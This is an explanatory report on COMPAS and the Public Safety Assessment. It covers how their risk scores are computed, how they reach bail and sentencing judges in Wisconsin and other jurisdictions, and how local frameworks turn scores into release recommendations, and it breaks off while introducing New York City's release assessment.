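# COMPAS and other risk scores in bail and sentencing decisions, and how far judges follow them

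## Where judges meet risk scores

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to be arrested again or to miss a court date. Courts in many parts of the United States give judges these scores at the bail hearing, soon after arrest, and again at sentencing, after a conviction. The best-known tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial risk and needs assessment from Northpointe, now equivant. At the bail stage, many courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose scoring method is published. Neither tool binds the judge, but people disagree about how much freedom judges have in practice.

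### From arrest to the bail hearing

Suppose police in Madison, Wisconsin, arrest a man for burglary. Before his first court appearance, an assessor fills in a worksheet for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) covering his age and criminal record. The worksheet, an appendix to the Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*, yields a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear, another for new arrest, and a flag for elevated risk of violence. A local table, the decision framework, turns the scores into a recommendation. County officials write this table to fit local law and their policy preferences. The PSA "does not direct a judicial officer to release or detain a person", according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019).

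The sheet goes to a judge or a court commissioner, the judicial officer who usually handles first appearances in Dane County. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes two main options at the hearing. Release on recognizance, which the county calls a signature bond, lets the man go on a promise to return, without paying any money. Cash bail requires him to deposit a set sum first. The commissioner can also add conditions such as drug testing, monitoring or an order to stay away from someone.

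The choice between cash bail and a signature bond does not determine whether a defendant goes home. Some defendants pay their cash bail and leave, while others with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration officials or another agency have asked the jail to hold them. Wisconsin bars commercial bail bondsmen, so a defendant there cannot pay a company a fee to put up the money. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that courts across the country often set cash bail at amounts they know the defendant can't afford, and in those cases the bail works as detention.

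At a hearing in May 2018, Commissioner Brian Asmus considered bail for a defendant who faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. The recommendation from the risk assessment was a signature bond with no conditions. Asmus said the question of cash bail was a "close call" and followed the recommendation, according to the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*.

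In Wisconsin, a judge can ordinarily require money bail only after finding it necessary to ensure that the defendant returns to court, and can set it no higher than that purpose requires (Wisconsin Legislature, *Bail and Other Conditions of Release*, 2026). If the defendant is accused of a violent crime, which the statute defines to include burglary, the judge may consider all the circumstances, including the need to protect the community from serious harm. Legislators drafted the constitutional amendments behind this broader test after a man out on bail drove into a Christmas parade in Waukesha in 2021 and killed six people. Voters ratified the amendments in April 2023 (Peterangelo, Tisdel and colleagues, *Cross Examination*, 2026).

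The statute also lists what a judge may consider, such as the gravity of the charges, past convictions, earlier bail violations, the strength of the evidence and the defendant's ability to pay. Risk scores are not on the list, though several of the listed factors overlap with their inputs.

Most states made the same move much earlier, as bail policy turned towards public safety in the 1970s and 1980s. By the mid-2000s, the laws of at least 44 states and Washington, D.C., allowed judges to weigh community safety, according to the Brennan Center. In New York, the well-known exception, a 1971 law bars judges from considering "dangerousness" when they set bail. A failure-to-appear score therefore bears directly on the legal question there, while a score for new arrest, at least on paper, does not.

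### From conviction to sentence

If the man pleads guilty or a jury convicts him, a different official may prepare a presentence report on his background. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Presentence investigation* statute lets the court order this report and, in felony cases, assign it to the state Department of Corrections. The report is confidential, but the judge must disclose it to the defence lawyer and the prosecutor before sentencing.

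Sentencing judges receive COMPAS scores with the presentence report. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court later noted in its ruling on his case that his presentence report had a COMPAS assessment attached. Jared Hoy, a corrections official, said in a 2012 presentation that his department attached the assessment after any felony conviction in the state, according to an account quoted by the Milwaukee journalist Bruce Murphy.

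At sentencing, the judge first decides between prison and probation, and then the length. A Wisconsin prison sentence for a felony has two parts, a fixed term of confinement and a fixed term of supervision in the community, and the judge sets both. Using COMPAS here is somewhat awkward, because Northpointe designed it to help corrections staff plan treatment and supervision. Slides from the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS* presentation list "In/Out Decision Tool", a tool for deciding whether a defendant goes to prison, among the things COMPAS is not.

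### Why the two decisions differ

At a bail hearing, the judge's main concern is what the defendant might do in the next few months. A good forecast of missed court dates and new arrests would address much of that concern, but the judge would still have to decide how much risk justifies jailing someone who is legally innocent.

Sentencing also takes account of the crime already committed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Curtis E. Gallion* (2004) names four objectives that a judge may pursue: protection of the community, punishment, rehabilitation, and deterrence of others. The judge must say in open court which of them matter most in the case and why the sentence serves them. A recidivism score is relevant to protecting the community and, less directly, to rehabilitation. It contains no information about how much punishment the crime deserves or whether a harsh sentence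 would deter others.

*Gallion* illustrates how the seriousness of a crime is separate from the risk that the offender will commit another. Curtis Gallion, driving drunk and fast through Milwaukee, ran a red light and killed a passenger in another car. The writer of the presentence report recommended 13 to 16 years in prison. The judge heard from the victim's mother, father, teacher and employer, and imposed 21 years. The death would have been just as grave if Gallion had been certain never to drink and drive again. Conversely, a judge may think a long sentence disproportionate for a shoplifter, even one who is almost certain to steal again.

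A judge can fully accept a risk score's prediction and still impose a sentence that appears to ignore it, while other judges reject the prediction itself. In *State v. Samsa*, decided by the Wisconsin Court of Appeals in 2014, the sentencing judge had a COMPAS report that rated the defendant a low risk to reoffend. The judge did not believe the rating, read the high scores on the report's "needs" scales as signs of greater danger, and imposed the maximum term of confinement.

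The two kinds of departure look alike to researchers, who see a judge's decision but cannot infer the judge's own forecast from it because other aims also influenced the decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the omitted payoff problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in the courts. The problem is smaller at the bail stage, where the law allows fewer aims, which is one reason some of the most careful comparisons of judges and algorithms use bail cases.

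### How the tools reached the courtroom

Formal prediction began with parole, at the end of the criminal justice process. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared the records of about 3,000 men released from Illinois prisons and gave each man a point for every background factor associated with success on parole. The method suited parole boards, which had to decide who could safely leave early.

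Later tools added factors that a corrections agency might hope to change. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which came into use in the 1990s, drew on decades of work in clinical psychology and criminology. Its makers offered it as a systematic alternative to a clinician's personal judgement. Northpointe created COMPAS in 1998 along similar lines, combining criminal history with "criminogenic needs" such as drug use, unemployment and criminal friends. The foundation now called Arnold Ventures developed the PSA in the early 2010s and returned to a simpler set of nine factors drawn from age and criminal history.

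Wisconsin abolished parole for felonies committed from 2000 onwards, which gave sentencing judges part of the parole board's job. When they set a prison term, they must now guess how dangerous the defendant will be years later. The *Gallion* court recognized this. It said that knowing "a defendant's propensity for causing harm" would help judges, and encouraged them to ask for fuller presentence reports. Eight years after the ruling, the Department of Corrections adopted COMPAS across the state.

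The Wisconsin Department of Corrections still uses COMPAS, mainly after sentencing. Probation and parole agents use it to plan each person's case, and its risk scores set the level of supervision, subject to staff review. On June 30, 2025, 44.6% of the roughly 63,600 people under community supervision were at the high level and 14.7% were at the low level, according to the department's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). The same agents also carry out investigations for sentencing courts. The report lists this as a separate duty and does not mention COMPAS in connection with it, so Hoy's 2012 description remains the clearer evidence of what judges receive. The department plans to add another score to presentence investigations, from ODARA, a Canadian tool that estimates the risk of further assaults on a partner.

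Pretrial scoring varies by county. The Wisconsin Court System's *Pretrial Program* page shows that seven Wisconsin counties joined a state pilot programme built around the PSA, and that others, including Dane, run their own pretrial programmes. In Cascade County, Montana, staff completed 471 PSAs in felony cases during 2025, according to quarterly figures in the Montana Office of Court Administrator's *Cascade* (2026). A slide in the Hawaii State Legislature's *2026 Criminal Justice and Civil Liberties* (2026) says that 23 other states have bail laws that provide for pretrial risk assessment. The tools' uses also overlap. COMPAS has a pretrial scale, and Broward County, Florida, has used COMPAS scores in bail decisions.

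Most of these tools are what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call actuarial, meaning that they give each of a few facts a fixed weight and add up the results. Calling them artificial intelligence, as people often do, is misleading. The PSA's weights appear to come from an ordinary regression, rounded to whole numbers so that staff can add them easily. Equivant publishes little about how COMPAS works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one working example of modern machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board, which used a random forest, a method that combines the results of many decision trees. One likely reason for the slow uptake is that a complicated model has little to discover in a few facts about age, criminal record and employment.

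### Three views, and two things to measure

There are three main views of what happens when a judge receives one of these scores.

- A score is lawful advice so long as the judge knows its limits and has independent reasons for the decision, which is roughly what the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *State v. Loomis* in 2016.
- Scores steer judges whatever the law says, and courts should keep them out because they carry racial bias into the decision, a charge that Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, made famous.
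- Judges pay too little attention to scores, and would jail fewer people or prevent more crime if they followed good predictions more often.

These views rest partly on values, but they also involve different claims about how judges behave, and it is easy to test those claims with the wrong measure. Alignment is how often a judge's decision matches the tool's recommendation, whatever the reason. Influence is how much the decision changes because the judge saw the score. Commissioner Asmus's "close call" counts towards alignment. It also counts as influence only if he would have decided differently without the recommendation, which nobody can observe.

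Researchers can distinguish a score's influence on judges from mere agreement with it by randomly choosing which cases come with a score. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this in Dane County. In 943 cases the judge did not receive the PSA, and the researchers later worked out what it would have recommended. The judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail matched that recommendation 69.9% of the time, even though the PSA could not have influenced the decision.

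Much of that agreement would be expected by chance. The judge chose a signature bond in about 75% of these cases, and the PSA system recommended one in about 64%. At those rates, they would agree about 57% of the time even if their choices were independent. The rest presumably arises because the judge and the score both respond to some of the same facts, such as a long criminal record.

In the 948 cases where the judge received the PSA, the decision matched its recommendation 75.5% of the time, 5.6 percentage points more often than in cases where the judge did not receive it (standard error 2.0). That difference is the evidence that the PSA influenced judges, and it is far smaller than the overall rate of agreement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate for judges who saw the PSA, but the trial's own counts show that this was the rate for cases where judges did not see it. The 5.6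 points are also a net change. If the PSA moved some decisions towards its recommendation and others away from it, it changed the bail decision for more than 5.6% of defendants.

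## How COMPAS turns answers into a score from 1 to 10

COMPAS produces a risk score in four steps. An assessor records facts about a person, the software groups some of those facts into scales, a formula adds the scales and the person's age into a raw score, and the software ranks the raw score against a comparison group. That rank, from 1 to 10, is the score on the printout. The main public description of the method is equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019), a manual for corrections staff. The 2020 revision of the Ohio Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Pretrial and Risk Assessment Tool List* (2017) reprints it. The manual omits the formula's weights, so outsiders cannot recalculate anyone's score.

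### The questions

COMPAS uses criminal records, an interview and the person's own answers to a questionnaire. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) report in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that most defendants in Broward County answer the questions when they arrive at the jail, and staff enter the answers into the software. Some items are matters of record, such as how often a court has sentenced the person to 30 days or more in jail. Others ask for opinions, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job that pays above the minimum wage. Some questions are about relatives, including whether the person's mother has ever been arrested.

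The full questionnaire has up to 137 items, according to Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. That number has caused some confusion because most of the items don't affect the risk scores. When a paper in *Science Advances* described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, the company, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the great majority were "needs factors". An earlier edition of the manual, Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), gives 28 items for the violent recidivism score and 25 for the general one.

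Most of the other items count toward the need scales, which cover problems such as debt, unstable housing and criminal friends. In the 2019 guide, equivant writes that these scales "are not meant to be predictive", although many correlate modestly with later arrests. The judge in *Samsa* who took high need scores as a sign of danger therefore used them in a way their makers did not intend.

### Three risk scales

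COMPAS has separate risk scales for general recidivism, violent recidivism and pretrial release. An agency can choose which ones to run, so a pretrial office may use only the pretrial release scale. The table is based on equivant's descriptions.

| Scale | What it predicts | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General recidivism | Any new misdemeanour or felony within two years | Past arrests and sentences, drug history, vocational and educational problems, current age, age at first arrest |
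| Violent recidivism | A new offence against a person | History of violence, history of noncompliance, vocational and educational problems, current age, age at first arrest |
| Pretrial release | Failure to appear or a new felony arrest before the case ends | Felony as top charge, pending case, past failure to appear, past arrest while on bail, past jail sentence, history of drug abuse, employment, length of residence |

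Published accounts differ on some of the inputs. The Center for Court Innovation's *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016), which tested the tool on people in New York's mental health courts, lists criminal associates and juvenile delinquency among the main sources of the general score. Equivant's guide mentions neither. The formula may have changed between versions, or one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

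The violent recidivism scale leaves out the current offence. A man who has just committed a serious assault can get a low score if he is middle-aged and has no earlier arrests. Equivant says it left the offence out because a violent current offence generally did not improve the forecast much once the model had the other inputs. A separate scale, Current Violence, records the details of the offence. A judge who assumes that the risk score reflects the seriousness of the crime would misread it.

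The pretrial scale came from a study of felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. It combines two outcomes in one number, so a defendant who tends to forget court dates can receive the same score as one who is likely to commit a felony. The difference matters in New York, where the law requires judges to consider only the risk of flight. COMPAS once had a separate failure-to-appear scale, which Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) describes as drawing largely on missed court dates, criminal involvement and unstable housing.

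Courts do not always use the scale that fits the decision. According to Rudin and her co-authors, officials in Broward County used a score meant for parole to make pretrial release decisions.

### The weighted sum

Equivant has published the general form of the violent recidivism formula. With a separate label for each weight, it is:

Raw score = − (w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

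Each of the last three inputs is a scale that combines several answers. The two ages lower the score, so of two people with the same record, the one who is older or was first arrested later in life scores lower. The other three inputs raise it. The company weighted each input by how strongly it was related to new violent offences in its study data, but has not published the weights.

Invented weights can still show how the formula works. Suppose two men, now aged 22 and 47, were both first arrested at 20 and have identical scores on the three scales.

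| Input | Invented weight | Man aged 22 | Man aged 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current age | −0.05 | −1.10 | −2.35 |
| Age at first arrest (20) | −0.04 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| History of violence (3) | +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Vocational and educational problems (20) | +0.03 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| History of noncompliance (2) | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| **Raw score** | | **−0.90** | **−2.15** |

In Northpointe's norm group, raw scores for violent recidivism ranged from −4.06 to 1.85 and averaged −1.73, so a negative raw score has no special meaning.

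The 22-year-old built up his record in two years, while the 47-year-old took 27 years. Rudin and colleagues note that a formula that just adds up its inputs leaves out the rate at which a person has committed crimes, which could be a useful predictor.

The real weights also give age a large role. The 2019 guide describes a 51-year-old man with five past arrests for assault, domestic violence, a violent property offence and a weapons offence. His history of violence puts him in the top tenth of the norm group, but his violent recidivism score is only 3, in the low band, partly because he was first arrested at 33. According to equivant, his score would be 8, in the high band, if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16.

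A young man with no violent arrests can also score high if he is unemployed, was first arrested early and has broken the terms of his supervision. Equivant compares this to car insurance, where a driver under 25 with poor credit may pay a high-risk premium without having had an accident. The comparison is statistically fair, but much of the argument over risk scores is about whether a court should treat a defendant the way an insurer treats a driver.

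### From raw score to rank

A raw score of −0.90 would mean little to a judge, so the software converts it into a decile score by comparing it with a norm group. Northpointe ranks the raw scores of everyone in the group from lowest to highest and divides them into ten roughly equal parts. A person whose raw score falls in the lowest tenth gets a 1, and a person in the highest tenth gets a 10. Northpointe explains that if a man scores 4, 60% of the group looks riskier than he does, 30% looks less risky, and the other 10% share his score.

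Northpointe's composite norm group contains 7,381 people, drawn from more than 30,000 assessments conducted between January 2004 and November 2005. About 53% of the cases came from probation agencies, 34% from state prisons and parole agencies, and 14% from jails. The company chose this mix to resemble the whole population under correctional supervision. Agencies can compare people with the composite group or with a narrower one, such as men on probation, and some have norm groups of their own.

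Under the published cut-off points for the composite group, a raw score above −1.00 and up to −0.60 falls in the ninth decile, so the 22-year-old in the invented example gets a 9. The 47-year-old's raw score of −2.15 falls in the fourth decile, which gives a 4.

Suppose the agency instead compares the 22-year-old with a hypothetical group of prisoners whose cut-off points are all half a point higher. His raw score is still −0.90, but it now falls in the seventh decile, which moves him from the high band to the medium one. His answers and his chance of being arrested again have not changed.

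A decile score is therefore a rank, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of a new offence. Estimating that chance requires knowing how often people with the same score went on to offend, which varies greatly between populations. In a California study that equivant cites, police rearrested 69% of released prisoners within two years. In a New York study of people on probation, they rearrested 17% within one year. The different follow-up periods explain part of the gap, but someone in the middle of the California group was still much more likely to be rearrested than someone in the middle of the New York group.

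In a New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services study of 16,303 people who began probation outside New York City in 2009, the rearrest rate rose with each step from 1 to 10 on the general recidivism scale. About 10% of the people fell into each decile, as intended.

COMPAS labels deciles 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Because each decile holds about a tenth of the norm group, about 40% of that group is low risk, 30% medium and 30% high. If everyone in the group became half as likely to reoffend and the company recalculated the cut-off points, about 30% would still be labelled high risk.

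The bands work differently on some need scales. A 5 for general recidivism is medium, but a 5 for substance abuse falls in the top band, which COMPAS labels "highly probable". Under the composite cut-off points, more than half the norm group falls in that band. In the California study, the substance abuse scale had almost no correlation with new arrests (0.02). A judge could easily mistake a long substance abuse bar for a warning about future crime.

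Some scales also have too few distinct values to make ten equal groups. On the history of violence scale, at least half the norm group has the lowest possible raw score, and the software gives all of them a 1. Under the published cut-off points, the next possible raw score converts to a 6. One extra raw point can therefore move a person from 1 to 6 on the chart, although it adds only one weighted point to the violent recidivism formula.

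Equivant expects staff to disagree with the computed risk level in about 10% of cases, and encourages them to override it and record why. It also says its scales identify groups of high-risk offenders, "not a particular high-risk individual".

### Wisconsin changes its norm group

Until January 2016, Wisconsin compared its defendants and prisoners with people from other states. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), a staff memo issued by Jared Hoy on January 15, announced that the department would switch to its own norm groups on January 25. The new group for the Core and Primary Needs versions of COMPAS consisted of 76,776 Wisconsin assessments, 60,817 of men and 15,959 of women. The software would rank people only against others of the same sex, which was already Northpointe's default.

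The department had good reasons for the change, since its new group was ten times the size of the old one and far more recent. It is also unclear who was in the old group. The memo lists Virginia and Massachusetts among the states that supplied the data, but a draft report by the Wisconsin Department of Corrections, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, lists Ohio and Georgia instead.

The draft report also shows that the choice of comparison group can shift scores. Using the old composite group lowered scale scores for people under community supervision in Wisconsin and raised them for people in its prisons. The report attributes this to the composite group's mix of people on probation and parole with people in jail and prison.

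Hoy told staff to expect only slight shifts in risk scores over time. The new norms did not apply to earlier assessments, so two men who gave identical answers, one on January 24 and the other on January 26, could have received different scores. The department also planned to keep adding assessments to the norm group and to adjust the cut-off points if necessary. A 7 from one year may therefore represent a slightly different raw score than a 7 from another.

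### An attempt to reconstruct the formula

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her co-authors tried to work out the formula from the scores. They used the Broward County records that ProPublica, the news organization behind *Machine Bias*, had published, and added probation data from the county clerk. They had nearly all the criminal history items but none of the answers about work, schooling or drugs.

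They began with age. In the published formula, only the two ages can lower a score. A person with no earlier arrests and the lowest possible score on every other scale should therefore have the lowest possible raw score for their age. On a plot of everyone's raw score against age, the bottom edge of the points should show the effect of age alone. That edge would be a straight line if each year had a fixed weight, as in equivant's formula.

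In the Broward data, the relationship between age and raw score was a curve. Rudin and colleagues estimated that each extra year of age lowered the raw violent score by about 0.2 points up to age 21, by 0.07 points from then until the mid-thirties, and by less than 0.03 points after 48. One more year therefore made roughly eight times as much difference at 20 as at 50.

On their estimated curve, an 18-year-old with no criminal history and the most favourable answers to every other question would have a raw score of about −1.9, the lowest possible at that age. Ranked against Northpointe's composite group, that score is a 5, or medium risk. The exact decile is uncertain because Broward County may use a different norm group and the researchers fitted the curve to only 92 people. Still, the estimate suggests that youth alone could keep a defendant out of the low band.

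The researchers then subtracted the effect of age and tried to predict the rest of each score from criminal history, using several machine learning methods. The predictions were poor, so the researchers concluded that both recidivism scores seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history, which would be surprising in a tool of this kind. They also listed other possible explanations, including flaws in their own data and the missing questionnaire answers.

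They also disputed ProPublica's finding that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants even after adjusting for age, criminal history and other factors. ProPublica's model sorted defendants into three broad age groups, which is too coarse if the score changes rapidly with age among young defendants. Once the model included the curve for age, adding race barely improved its predictions. This result concerns only what goes into the formula, so it does not settle whether the scores make more mistakes about Black defendants, which was ProPublica's better-known charge.

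Two equivant researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, published a reply, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote in their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza called the formula in the guide "a clearly informal description" for practitioners and said that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. They also pointed out that COMPAS counts past arrests, whereas Rudin's team had counted charges.

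The first point is in effect a concession about age. If the software transforms age before applying the weight, the effect can be curved, as Rudin's team had inferred. The published formula is then incomplete but not strictly false, since statisticians still call a model linear when it adds up transformed inputs. But a reader of the guide could not have known about the transformation, and the guide refers to the risk scales as "linear equations".

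Equivant's point about arrests was stronger. When Rudin's team repeated the analysis with arrests instead of charges, they found a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history. They accepted that cleaner data might allow that part of the formula to be recovered. Their finding on age has held up well, but the claim that criminal history hardly matters looks doubtful.

### What remains secret

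Much of COMPAS is public, including the inputs, whether each input raises or lowers the violent recidivism score, the score bands, and the cut-off points for the composite norm group. Equivant has not published the weights, how it transforms age, or the rules for combining individual answers into scales such as history of violence.

Jackson and Mendoza argued that secrecy was less of a problem than critics suggested, because every agency that uses the tool has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues answered that the person being scored does not have this access, a problem Eric Loomis also raised when he challenged his sentence. They added that the company was by then trying to make its model public under a patent.

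The missing details make it hard to find mistakes. Rudin's team identified several Broward defendants with long records and very low scores for violence. One man had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, and scored 1. Someone may have typed in the wrong number of arrests, or the formula may have worked as designed, since equivant warns that older people with a violent past can score low. Without the weights, the researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

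They also warned that almost every questionnaire could contain multiple errors if staff entered just 1% of answers wrongly, which overstates the problem. With 137 items and independent mistakes, about three-quarters of questionnaires would have at least one error and about 40% would have two or more. Only 28 items affect the violent recidivism score, so roughly a quarter of defendants would have an error in at least one of those. That is still a lot of people, and a defendant who finds an extra arrest on the form cannot work out whether it raised the score from 7 to 8.

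## How failure-to-appear scores become release recommendations

The publishers of some failure-to-appear tools disclose every weight, so a defendant who finds a mistake on the form can work out how much it changes the score. But courts differ on what counts as missing court, and local officials have to decide what to recommend to judges for each score.

### What counts as missing court

The PSA counts a failure to appear when a person misses a pretrial hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar, according to *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a scoring guide from the tool's publisher, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research. Under this rule, a woman who misses a hearing because she is in hospital has not failed to appear if the judge just sets a new date.

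Counties don't all apply the rule the same way. A 2021 worksheet from San Luis Obispo County, California, counts a past missed date only if the court issued a warrant. In Dane County, either a missed hearing or a warrant for one could count against a defendant's history, according to the definitions in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). To measure whether defendants later missed court, the researchers counted only unexcused absences that led to a bench warrant, a judge's order to arrest someone who did not appear.

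The choice of rule can greatly change the measured rate. Suppose a county releases 100 defendants, each with five hearings. Twenty of them miss at least one hearing, and together they miss 25. Judges issue warrants for 12 of the 20 and give the others a new date. The county could truthfully report a failure-to-appear rate of 20% (defendants who missed any hearing), 12% (defendants with a warrant) or 5% (hearings missed). If it switched from the first measure to the second, its reported rate would fall by 40% even though no more defendants came to court.

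Counting warrants also makes the failure-to-appear rate depend on judges. A county with patient judges will seem to have more reliable defendants than a county where judges issue a warrant after the first missed hearing. *What Predicts Failure to Appear for Court Hearings?*, a study of four Arizona counties, found that the likelihood of a failure to appear depended on where a court handled the case, as well as on the characteristics of the defendant and the case. Differences in warrant practice may partly explain the effect of location, though distance from the courthouse or the number of hearings could also matter.

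None of these rules distinguishes a defendant who flees the state from one who forgets the date, falls ill or has no way to get to the courthouse. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) objects that the tools conflate flight with nonappearance and encourage courts to respond with jail or restrictive conditions. Jail is a drastic response to forgetfulness, so the objection to how courts respond is a good one. It is a weaker argument against forecasting missed dates at all. A hearing usually cannot go ahead without the defendant, whatever the reason for the absence, and the question under bail law in states such as Wisconsin is whether the person will return.

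### The COMPAS pretrial scale

The COMPAS pretrial scale combines missed court dates with new felony arrests. A factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019), which Northpointe's research staff reviewed, describes how the company built it. The researchers used data on 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, who were assessed between 2005 and 2008 and released at some point before trial. They picked 38 candidate variables from the full COMPAS assessment, dropped those that largely duplicated others, and used statistical selection to cut the list further.

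A later version, PRRS-II, uses the eight inputs listed earlier for the pretrial scale. Half the Kent County cases fell in the medium band.

PRRS-II leaves out age, which has a large effect on the COMPAS recidivism scales. Northpointe found that omitting age lowered accuracy slightly, from an adjusted AUC of 0.688 to 0.673. The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who missed court or picked up a new felony arrest scored higher than one who did neither. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

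The scale combines missed hearings and new arrests, which require different precautions. A no-contact order, for example, may protect a victim but won't help a defendant remember a court date. Equivant later designed a simpler pretrial tool for California with seven unweighted items. It tested that tool against the two outcomes separately and together (equivant, 2020), so a county can at least check how well the score works for each.

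### Scoring a defendant on the PSA

The PSA scores failure to appear separately from the other outcomes it predicts, using only four of its nine factors. None of its scores use employment, housing or drug use, so staff can complete the form without an interview.

Suppose police arrest a 30-year-old man for felony theft, and he has no other case pending. Five years ago he served 60 days in jail for a nonviolent felony. Eighteen months ago he missed a hearing in a shoplifting case, and the judge issued a warrant. He later pleaded guilty to the shoplifting, a misdemeanour. The publisher's tables give him these points.

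| Factor | His answer | Points for failure to appear | Points for new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 30 | Not used | 0 |
| Another case pending at arrest | No | 0 | 0 |
| Any past conviction | Yes | 1 | Not used |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | Yes | Not used | 1 |
| Past felony conviction | Yes | Not used | 1 |
| Past violent conviction | No | Not used | 0 |
| Failures to appear in the past two years | One | 2 | 1 |
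| Failure to appear more than two years ago | No | 0 | Not used |
| Past sentence to incarceration | Yes | Not used | 2 |
| **Total points** | | **3** | **5** |
| **Score from 1 to 6** | | **4** | **4** |

The ninth factor, whether the current offence is violent, affects only the violence flag. The flag requires four points, and he has one, for his past convictions.

The missed hearing accounts for two of his three failure-to-appear points. If the judge in the shoplifting case had set a new date and issued no warrant, the absence would not count under the publisher's definition. His failure-to-appear score would fall from 4 to 2, and his new-arrest score from 4 to 3. Under Dane County's broader definition, the absence would still count and both scores would stay at 4.

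The conversion from points to scores is coarse. Three and four points both convert to a score of 4, so another missed hearing from three years ago would not have changed his score. A score of 6 requires the worst answer on all four factors: a pending case, a past conviction, at least two recent failures to appear and at least one older failure.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Core Requirements* (2022) forbids counties that use the PSA to change its factors, points or scaling. Counties make their own choices at the next step.

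### Two 4s in New Jersey and New Orleans

The publisher now calls the local decision framework a release conditions matrix. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has twelve steps. In the early steps, staff check for certain serious charges, a score of 6 on either scale, or a violence flag combined with a violent current charge. None of these applies to the man accused of theft, so staff look up his two scores in a grid. The recommendation is release with the second level of monitoring, which means one phone call and one face-to-face meeting a month.

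The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* places a defendant with the same two scores, both 4s, in the fourth of five risk levels. The recommendation is still release, but with "intensive" supervision, which doubles the contact to two phone calls and two meetings a month. The forecast is the same in both places, so the difference comes from how local officials decided to treat those scores.

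Changing the charge shows even more clearly that the recommendation depends on policy as well as prediction. If police had arrested the man for carrying a handgun without a permit, his scores would still be 4 and 4, but New Jersey's framework would raise his monitoring by one level. If the charge were first-degree robbery, his failure-to-appear score would still be 4, but the framework would recommend no release and staff would not use the grid.

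Officials add these exceptions because the two main PSA scores do not reflect how serious the current charge is. In New Mexico, 52.9% of the charges in cases where the PSA system recommended release on recognizance were violent, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Failure to Appear and New Criminal Activity Outcome Measures for Preventive Detention*. A person with a clean record who is charged with a serious assault can score 1 on both scales. A county may reasonably want to supervise that person more closely because of the harm a new offence could cause or how the public would react to it, but the scores measure neither.

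Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves every decision about the grid to a local team, from the colour of each box to the level of release in it. The team usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police. They make these decisions before they know how often local defendants with each score come back to court, because nobody has yet used the PSA there. In the places where researchers developed and tested it, defendants who scored 1 had a success rate of about 90%, but the guide warns that the local rate may differ.

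Some frameworks also depart from the advice of the publisher, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research. Its *Promoting Success* says the matrix should never include detention, yet New Jersey's has boxes marked "No Release Recommended". The publisher's sample matrices leave out money bail, but Dane County's framework recommended it, with four options ranging from a signature bond to cash bail of more than $2,500.

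Every framework rests on the assumption that the conditions it recommends will help, which a risk score cannot show. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that a risk score describes what would happen if the court did not intervene. It does not distinguish defendants whom supervision would bring back to court from those who would miss the hearing anyway or do worse under supervision. Imai and colleagues propose scores that account for the outcome of each possible decision, but have not yet built one for courts to use.

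The publisher's guide describes the evidence on pretrial monitoring as mixed. Two studies found that it improved attendance most among people at moderate or higher risk, and two found that it either had no effect on low-risk people's results or worsened them. These findings give some support to grids that reserve supervision for higher scores, but they don't show whether someone with two scores of 4 needs one meeting a month or two.

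### New York City's 25 points

New York City's Release Assessment assesses only whether people are likely to attend court, in keeping with the state's rule against basing bail on dangerousness. An earlier version, used from 2003 to 2019, recommended for or against release on recognizance. The behavioural design organization ideas42 (2021) describes redesigning the tool with the mayor's office, the nonprofit Criminal Justice Agency and two research groups. Before arraignment, the first court appearance, the agency's staff interview people in the holding cells and look up their criminal records.

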